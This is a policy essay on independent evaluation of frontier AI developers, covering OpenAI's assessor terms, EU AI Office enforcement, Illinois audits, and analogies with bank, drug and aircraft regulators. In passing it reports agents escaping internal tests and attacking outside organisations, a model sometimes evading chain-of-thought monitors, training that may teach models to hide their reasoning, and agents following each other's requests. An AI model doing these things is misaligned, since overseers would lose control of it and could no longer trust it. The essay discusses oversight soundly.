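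Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. thezvi writes that this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer that Goodfire turned down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it provides little independent oversight, because the findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire recently.

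### The attestation rule

In its published report, Apollo can use what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which OpenAI calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was broken for part of a training run. If Apollo has access to the monitor's records, it can check them and report the failure, although OpenAI could still redact confidential details. If the records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the employee said. If OpenAI doesn't agree to, readers will learn only that Apollo could not settle some question.

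There is a good argument for a rule like this. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and OpenAI might be unable to correct a false claim publicly without revealing secrets. Confirmed claims also make a report more reliable than anonymous remarks do.

But the rule keeps a remark out of the report unless OpenAI confirms it. During the Hugging Face inquiry, an OpenAI researcher told METR's team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they had followed each other's requests. The team had no scope to investigate this, but it published the remark as a possible explanation. OpenAI could have redacted it and chose not to. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could keep a remark like this out without redacting it, by declining to confirm it.

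The rule also works badly with the limits on whom Apollo can talk to. OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee not on the list therefore couldn't discuss a complaint in detail without OpenAI first knowing about the conversation. Even for approved staff, a request for attestation might reveal who had said what, especially if only a few people knew about the problem. After the October dismissals, some employees may not want to take that risk.

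Apollo's other publication terms are better than those for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then tell readers how much the redaction weakens their ability to judge that conclusion.

### Altman's pledge

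On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for that work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Balesni later wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked his colleagues why these talks were happening at all, since Altman had already publicly promised the access.

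The November terms fall short of ordinary employee-level access. An OpenAI employee can normally talk to colleagues who are not on an approved list and read at least some internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She said interviews matter because employees can point out what researchers have missed. By contrast, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

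Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and has given each organisation different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but this criticism concerns terms that OpenAI and the assessors have published. This approval power could be harmless if OpenAI uses it for security checks, but it would be much more serious if the company used it to exclude its critics.

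thezvi is glad that the assessments are happening and considers all four organisations good choices, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is perhaps the most important omission, because an employee with wide access might notice such a failure while working on something else. An assessor who sees only the records for one question probably won't. The three dismissed researchers have also criticised the terms, which they regard as a retreat from Altman's pledge and an easy way for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

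OpenAI argues that each assessor should get the access its investigation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The company says the field has no agreed standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. It presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

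Part of this argument is convincing. An agreed scope helps a small team finish its work, and most employees of a large company can't see everything either. OpenAI also has good reason to protect unreleased models and training data from theft. But it already requires assessors to work in a secure environment on its premises, which should make it harder to take files away. OpenAI has a weaker case for also choosing which employees assessors can question. It could let them speak to any willing employee and still review the report for secrets before publication.

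The assessors now seem less satisfied. In November, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. On 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. According to the article, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

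If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still disprove OpenAI's claim that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls, but it could not confirm the claim for the rest of the model's training or for OpenAI's other models.

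## Legal powers in Europe and the US states, and the staff behind them

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can order a developer to give outside testers as much access to a model as the developer's own employees have, whereas OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate for much less. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to investigate and fine developers and restrict their models. The British institute has none of these powers, but it has more than 100 technical staff, compared with only about 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

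From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors. The auditors will check whether a developer complies with its obligations, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

### What the AI Office can do

The office normally begins by asking for information. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list the information it wants and set a deadline. All developers of general-purpose models have to keep certain records and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models also have to address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

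If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it needs and when the developer must provide it. The access can include the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so a developer couldn't delay the work with the usage limits that other evaluators complain about.

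The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's servers normally reveals those questions to the developer, which could then train its next model on them, even by accident. Without logs, the office could reuse a secret test.

After an evaluation, the office can require the developer to fix a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, it must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that at first sight appears to show a breach of the Act.

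Because this power depends on a breach, it is weaker than a general power to stop dangerous models. If a developer had met the Act's other requirements and its model was still dangerous, the Commission would have to prove that the developer should have done more to fulfil its duty to reduce serious risks. Developers also don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, and a ban on European sales wouldn't stop a company from using the model in its own offices in California.

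The maximum fine is 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine if a developer breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence, or doesn't properly provide information that the office has requested. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the offence to impose the fine, though each new step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

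The maximum fine for a fast-growing company depends heavily on which year's turnover counts. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $138 million for 2025, but about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The larger sum is roughly five days of the company's compute commitments for the year to September 2027. A developer would probably worry more about losing access to the European market than about the fine.

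### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The safety team has 38 people and the regulation and compliance team has 34. Other counts of the safety staff are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

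If most of the 38 are technical, the office has between 20 and 38 people who can assess a model. Anthropic has about 80 technical employees for every member of the office's safety team, which also has to deal with OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that has pressed the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, because one serious evaluation could occupy a large part of the team.

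The office may soon grow. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, but Soares makes clear that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If they all went to the safety team, it would double in size. The safety and compliance teams together have 72 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

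The office may not be able to fill new posts quickly even when it has the money for them. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The total would have reached about 160 if nobody had left, but it was 145 in July 2026. In 2025 the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has since become the adviser. The office has attracted some strong researchers, including people from Google, Oxford and the UK institute.

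The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, choosing them from its 60-member Scientific Panel or from a list it has drawn up after an open call. It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating AI agents. METR already advises the AI Office under contract.

The independence rules could make it hard for the Commission to appoint experienced evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any staff, management or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with the developer concerned or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo have agreements with OpenAI, and METR uses large amounts of free tokens from developers. The Commission can still appoint an expert with such ties, but the developer could cite them in a written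 objection. Appointing an expert without them would be easier to defend, but that expert may never have tested an unreleased model.

### The office's first four months of enforcement

Until August the office depended on developers' goodwill. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute had already tested Mythos.

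The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is more likely to be right because his firm represents developers in the EU. One set covered security, the use of outside evaluators, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

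It isn't entirely clear whether developers had to answer these requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding and writes that a developer could be fined for ignoring one. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. The developers of the most capable models replied, and the office was still studying their answers in November.

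On 6 November the office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

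The office wants to know how many incidents there have been, which of them affected Europe and how the companies have changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it has also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak says he raised this problem for months before OpenAI fired him. If his account is accurate, the office is asking about the right problem, but OpenAI chooses who writes its reply.

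In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The case would test how far the Act reaches, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during internal tests, not while working for customers. Lawyers already disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the courts rejected that argument, the office would keep its powers over models on the market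 but would have much less control over what happens before a release.

The AI Office can act without a developer's consent, but the Commission may hesitate to use that power if it expects new US tariffs in return. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

So far the office has mainly requested information, which is the power that needs the fewest staff because the developer's employees do most of the work. An evaluation would require the office to write tests, run them and read the results. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the Act's strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much compute a company has used and how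 its models performed in tests. The office has the legal power to check them, but it would need more people to do so routinely.

### Illinois and the question of who pays

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission an annual independent audit and publish a summary of it, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The auditor will check compliance. A bad result could embarrass a company or give the state a reason to investigate, but these requirements don't let the auditor block a release.

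Since developers will commission these audits, they will presumably choose and pay the auditors. This creates the same conflict of interest as Anthropic's contract with Accenture. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has suggested two alternatives. The industry could pay into a common fund, or each developer could pay for its audit but not be allowed to choose the auditor. He cites financial auditing, which has had similar conflicts of interest for decades, as a warning.

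Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he launched in January 2026. AVERI supported the Illinois bill. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models, and METR has a similar rule. Unless they change these policies, neither could charge a developer for an audit under SB 315, so they would have to work for free or find someone else to pay. Most of the new audit work under the law could therefore go to commercial firms that have fewer objections to taking developers' money.

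AVERI has also worked on secrecy, a problem any auditor will face. In August 2026 it published a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, in which AVERI never saw the model's weights and Google never saw the questions. Both sides approved the software in advance, then sent encrypted material to a protected part of a computer that neither could look into. Only AVERI could decrypt the results.

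The protection added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the system was secure. The model also ran on a single chip, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with the largest models. If it works well with them, evaluators elsewhere could keep their tests secret even without the AI Office's power to switch off a developer's logs.

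### California, Congress and the White House

Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or damage. A developer that failed an assessment could have lost this protection but kept selling its model. The protection is an inexpensive way to attract developers, but if a certifier made a mistake, the people harmed by the model would bear some of the cost.

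The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor. A register would help a state count its auditors and could exclude those that behave badly, but being on it doesn't show that a firm can assess a frontier model.

A federal law could create much more demand for auditors. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require audits but leave stricter state laws in place, so Illinois could keep any part of SB 315 that went further. Congress had not passed the bill by early December. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

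The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for hiring auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. But nobody can take a company to court for appointing a weak auditor or ignoring the auditor's findings.

The accord could still be useful if it gives companies and auditors practice before audits become compulsory. It could also do harm if Congress comes to see brief, friendly reviews as normal and writes them into law.

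### Following a policy and being safe

Compliance audits are easiest when rules are precise, but developers' safety policies leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's existing AI law and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers severe risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It sorts most of these risks into three tiers by what a model can do.

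An auditor could check that OpenAI tested a model before deployment, compared the results with thresholds it had set in advance, and recorded why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. But under the framework, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "a holistic judgment". If OpenAI considered the evidence and wrote down its reasons, an auditor might have to conclude that it had complied, even if the decision was bad.

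For example, one criterion for the second loss-of-control tier is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI ran these tests and considered the results. Whether "sometimes" is often enough to be dangerous is a safety judgment, and experts who agree on the facts could disagree about it. OpenAI also describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, so it may change them as it learns more.

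A series of reasonable decisions can also lead to a dangerous result. Apollo Research gives the example of a developer that notices alarming reasoning during training and then trains the model on examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once might be sensible, but doing it repeatedly may teach the model to hide its reasoning, even though every step was documented and allowed. An auditor using a checklist could approve each step, so Apollo wants outsiders to examine the whole training process, as MINT Research describes.

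Compliance audits can still answer questions that testing a model can't, such as whether OpenAI followed its incident response plan after the Hugging Face attack, a question METR's inquiry didn't cover. A company that knows an auditor will read its records next year may also keep better records and break fewer of its own rules.

A developer with a vague policy can pass an audit more easily than one with strict limits, which gives companies a reason to promise less. A legislature could reduce this incentive by setting minimum standards for the policies or by asking auditors to judge whether a policy is adequate. The second option would make the audit more like a safety assessment, which far fewer people are qualified to carry out.

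### How many auditors there are

Nobody has counted the people who could audit a frontier developer, so the figures here are a rough estimate. If Andrew Freedman's "few dozen" evaluators means about 30 organisations, with ten people each who have relevant technical skills, there would be about 300 in total. An average of ten may be too high, since METR, one of the best-known evaluators, has 27 technical staff. Most of these people specialise in one kind of risk. If one in ten also understands how developers train models and make decisions, about 30 people in the world could lead a full audit. The average of ten and the one-in-ten share are both guesses, and the true number might be 20 or 100.

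The number of people needed depends on what the audits cover. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on one subject, the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. At that rate, an audit of five subjects would take 140 person-weeks. If eight companies are above the Illinois threshold, their audits would take 1,120 person-weeks, or about 25 people working full-time for a year, which is less than a tenth of the 300. But if each audit needs a team of 20 for the whole year, all eight would need 160 people, more than half of the 300.

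The same people also test models before release, work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and can apply for jobs at the AI Office or the British institute. Some will have to turn down audits because they have recently worked for the developer. If the AI Office filled all 38 of its proposed posts with existing evaluators, it would take about one in eight of the 300.

Compliance audits can draw on a larger workforce. Accounting and consulting firms have thousands of people who know how to check records, interview staff and follow up on discrepancies, and a few AI specialists could guide each team. Illinois has given the field until 2028 to prepare, which is long enough to train people for these audits. It's much harder to train someone in a year to decide whether a model that sometimes evades its monitors is safe to use.

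## Could evaluators decide how much autonomy AI gets?

Independent evaluators don't have the staff or access to approve every increase in AI autonomy at every frontier developer. But it looks feasible for a small body to refuse permission for a few high-risk changes, provided the law requires developers to prove their case and show the evaluator how they use AI internally.

### What a binding decision requires

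An evaluator that only advises can report that a developer's safeguards are too weak for its AI agents to work without human review, and leave the decision to the developer. An evaluator with binding authority has to decide whether the agents may start working without review, and later whether they may continue.

To do that, it has to know which agents will have the new freedom, which systems they can reach and who can stop them. The developer's public products reveal very little of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor can find a company's best-known product well controlled and miss a riskier internal tool with broader permissions.

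The risk can also change after the evaluator decides how much autonomy to allow. Developers often change the model, and even with the same model, a new tool or a looser filter can alter the risk. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a permission that covered only one model might need renewing about once a month. The evaluator would need steady monitoring data and prompt notice of important changes.

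A developer can't wait indefinitely for an answer, so the law would have to set a deadline and specify what happens if the evaluator misses it. If a missed deadline counts as permission, as in the American AI Security Act, an understaffed evaluator loses its power to decide whenever it is too busy to answer in time. If it counts as refusal, the same evaluator could hold up harmless changes for months.

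A developer would probably appeal an expensive refusal, and the evaluator would have to defend its reasons. METR's work on Anthropic suggests that this could be hard. In its formal review in November, METR said only that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, while METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as thezvi reports. The developer's lawyers would quote the more tentative statement. A court could review redacted evidence in private, but it would still need a rule for deciding under so much uncertainty.

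The evaluator must also be able to withdraw permission, which gets harder with time. If AI agents wrote a company's code for a year without human review, its engineers couldn't return to reading every change without stopping most work. An evaluator that knew this might tolerate problems it would have rejected at the start. To make withdrawal easier, it could require the company to have a tested fallback, such as a slower mode in which agents make fewer changes and people read all of them.

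### How many assessors it would take

Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's team at Anthropic each have six people. A body whose decisions bind developers might need a team of that size at each developer for each of four areas: what the models can do, whether they try to escape human control, whether the developer's monitoring and security would stop them, and whether the developer follows its own rules. For five developers, that would be 120 full-time assessors.

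They would also need managers, lawyers, security staff and engineers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, is a useful guide to how many. Bank examiners make up 66% of its employees (OCC, 2026). The last column of the table applies that share to the AI assessors.

| Assumptions | Assessors | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 developers, 4 areas, 3 people each | 60 | 91 |
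| 3 developers, 4 areas, 6 people each | 72 | 109 |
| 5 developers, 2 areas with 6 people each, 2 areas with a shared pool of 12 each | 84 | 127 |
| 5 developers, 4 areas, 6 people each | 120 | 182 |
| 8 developers, 4 areas, 6 people each | 192 | 291 |
| 5 developers, 4 areas, 12 people each | 240 | 364 |

Six people per area may be too few, because Apollo's six are working on a much narrower question. But sharing specialists between developers would greatly reduce the number of staff needed, since a virologist doesn't need to spend the whole year at one company.

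The number of decisions matters as much as the number of developers. Suppose each review takes four people six weeks. If each of the five developers asked for one decision a month, the reviews would keep about 31 people busy all year. At one a week, they would need about 136 people, more than the whole group of 120. The law would therefore have to restrict the evaluator to large changes and leave routine ones to the developers.

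Money would be a small obstacle if developers paid. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so 182 staff would cost about $64 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together seem to take in about $138 billion a year, though OpenAI's figure is unconfirmed. A levy of less than 5 cents on every $100 of their revenue would cover the cost.

Finding the people would be much harder. If about 300 people in the world have the relevant technical skills, as roughly estimated earlier, the body would need 40% of them. It would also need 20 team leaders, and perhaps only 30 people could lead a full audit of a developer.

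### Bank examiners

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners bank regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. The two cases are similar because a large bank, like an AI developer, knows its own risks better than any outsider does.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises about 1,000 institutions with $16.7 trillion in assets. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* puts its fiscal 2025 spending at $1.3 billion and its staff at the equivalent of 3,482 full-time employees. About 94% of its funding came from levies on banks and the rest from investments and other income, with none from Congress. A levy like this pays for staff without letting any one bank choose its examiner.

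In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, according to Curry (2012), who then headed the agency. The company had around 260,000 employees, or 4,000 per OCC examiner. At Anthropic, METR has one person for about every 880 employees. This comparison overstates METR's relative staffing, because many bank employees work in branches and other agencies also examined JPMorgan. But it shows that a supervisor can be tiny compared with the company it oversees.

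The examiners managed this by looking mainly at the bank's own risk controls instead of trying to check everything. They also met its directors and read its internal reports and audits. When they found a weakness, they told the bank to correct it, and could follow up with formal enforcement. The lead examiners generally had 20 or more years of experience. Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, says in Global Security Mag that large banks have rotating staff and "decades of examined process", while the evaluators at Anthropic are starting from almost nothing.

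Even experienced examiners missed important problems. In late 2011 and early 2012, a JPMorgan unit changed a trading strategy that was supposed to protect the bank against credit losses. From late January to March, the bank failed to send the OCC the required monthly reports on the unit's performance. Examiners met managers in April and asked for details, but were still assessing the position when its value collapsed at the end of the month. The loss reached about $6 billion. An opinion piece in American Banker argued that few OCC examiners knew enough about derivatives to understand such a transaction.

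Mike Kirk, who led OCC teams at JPMorgan and Citi, gave Banking Dive a similar account of Citi. He said the OCC lacked expertise in some areas and "missed a lot of things for a long period of time" while rating the bank satisfactory. His team began to uncover the extent of the problems in mid-2018, and the OCC issued a formal order in 2020. By 2026 the bank had improved a lot, but the order was still open. An AI developer could train several generations of models in the two years between the discovery and the order.

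Examiners who work inside a bank can also become too sympathetic to its managers. A review led by Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official, recommended moving long-serving resident examiners to shared offices away from the banks, American Banker reports. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends rotating staff in key roles for the same reason. Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators because few people can do the work and developers worry that someone who moves between companies will reveal their secrets.

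The levy hasn't protected the OCC from politics either. The agency expected its supervision staff to fall by about a fifth, from 3,090 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 to 2,455 in fiscal 2026, as the administration cut back bank regulation. Kirk called the loss of experienced people a "flood of talent". An AI evaluator funded by a levy could avoid CAISI's dependence on annual appropriations but still lose its staff under a hostile government.

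The comparison with AI is weakest when controls fail. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, because losses happen even when every control works. JPMorgan had $128 billion of its main form of capital, so the trading loss didn't threaten its survival. AI developers have no equivalent reserve against an agent that copies itself to outside computers, and nobody knows how to calculate the size of reserve they would need.

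### Drug review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. The company pays for the trials and has to show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists then examine the evidence, often reanalysing data on individual patients. Before the federal job cuts of 2025, the FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff.

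Industry fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Congress introduced the fees in 1992, when companies were complaining about slow reviews. The FDA used them to hire roughly 600 more people over the next five years, and reviews became much faster.

In return, the FDA accepted deadlines. It aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug isn't automatically approved, and the agency can still reject it.

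The deadlines may still affect the FDA's judgement. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their analysis. If the effect is real, AI evaluators could face the same problem, because developers would press them for decisions in weeks instead of months.

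An AI version of drug review would have two large advantages over current arrangements. The evaluator would not have to produce all the evidence itself, and fees would grow with the amount of work. Critics quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) make the same comparison, saying that letting AI companies write their own rules is like letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance.

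But a drug stays chemically the same after FDA approval, while a developer can change an agent's model, tools and instructions in a day. A model might also try to work out which answers its evaluators want to see, unlike patients in a drug trial. And a drug in a company's laboratory poses little danger to the public, whereas an AI agent may be most dangerous inside the company, where it has access to unreleased models and the software that monitors them.

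In 1992, the FDA could also recruit from a large supply of doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists. An AI evaluator given the same money now would have only a few hundred people to choose from.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with its shortage of staff by letting manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. Boeing paid those employees, while taxpayers and air travellers paid for the FAA's own staff.

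Delegation is attractive because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA could never afford to hire enough people to repeat their work. For decades, delegation also coincided with a very good safety record.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials didn't know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The deception affected what the agency required pilots to learn.

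In a 2016 internal survey of the employees acting for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Their pay and careers depended on the company whose work they were checking. The FAA could overrule them, but only if it knew of a problem with their decisions.

Delegating approval to developers' own employees would solve the staff shortage in AI, since Anthropic alone has roughly 3,000 technical employees. It would also create a stronger conflict of interest than the one at Boeing, because many of those employees hold shares worth far more than their salaries, and refusing approval could make those shares less valuable. Boeing's engineers had detailed standards that the FAA had built up over decades, but nobody has written comparable standards for deciding when an AI agent may work unsupervised.

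AI developers have also begun to delegate some checking to AI. If Claude writes a change, reviews it and helps prepare the safety evidence, the employee who approves the result may understand it less well than Boeing's engineers understood their aircraft. A delegated reviewer would at least have to show the evaluator which checks people did and which a model did.

### Staff, access or legal powers first?

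People who want stronger oversight disagree about what is holding it back. Some say the evaluators are too small. Neither METR nor the AI Office's safety unit could supply anywhere near the 120 assessors in the main estimate, and Barnes says METR is struggling to hire. Understaffing is a bigger problem when an evaluator makes binding decisions than when it gives advice, because an adviser can note what it didn't check and leave the choice to someone else.

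Every regulator is small compared with the companies it oversees. Sixty-five people supervised a bank with $1.8 trillion in assets, and a small team can find a fatal flaw in a large company's argument, as METR did in its critical review of May 2026. The OCC failed at Citi because it lacked expertise in particular areas, not because it had too few examiners overall. That is only partly reassuring, since expertise is what AI evaluators find hardest to hire. Evaluators seem too small to approve hundreds of changes a year, but not too small to make a few decisions a month.

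Barnes has also argued that developers' willingness to share access and information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity or expertise does. She thought this was especially true of work that takes little labour, such as reviewing a company's safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or having one METR employee observe how the company works. She acknowledged that METR couldn't promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading developer. If a test didn't happen because METR was too busy, she expected METR to say the developer was not at fault.

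There is good evidence for her view. Extra staff would not have given METR the transcripts it lacked on the first two visits of its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, but hiring alone can't close that gap.

But evaluators who get access to thousands of internal documents then have to read them, decide which matter and test the claims they contain. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Barnes's argument about access is consistent with her more recent complaint about hiring, because access was the first limit and capacity becomes the next as soon as a developer grants access. At Anthropic, where METR now has most of the access it asked for, capacity is probably already the tighter limit.

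Others think legal powers and fees have to come first, because they bring staff and access. Banks give examiners information because the law requires it, and a levy on the banks pays the examiners. Fees let the FDA hire hundreds of reviewers within a few years. A permanent body could offer long careers and train its own experts, which is difficult for an evaluator that depends on donors for income and on developers' goodwill for access.

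The AI Office is a counterexample. It has new powers, but it has mostly sent questions and has had trouble hiring. It is too early to call this a failure, since the powers are only four months old and the office has no levy. Its experience suggests that powers bring access fairly quickly but that hiring takes much longer.

One argument for letting voluntary work mature first is that a bad test does more harm as a legal requirement than as an experiment. If a law had based permission on METR's time horizon, developers and courts would have had to argue about a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that METR itself didn't trust. In March 2025 METR advised the US government to create narrow formal standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, and to prepare stronger interventions for use "as future circumstances may warrant".

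Fist, Khan and colleagues take a similar view in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want the government to learn more about automated AI research and improve its own expertise now. They would avoid creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A White House that removed a CAISI director after four days could also pressure an evaluator to refuse permission to a company it disliked.

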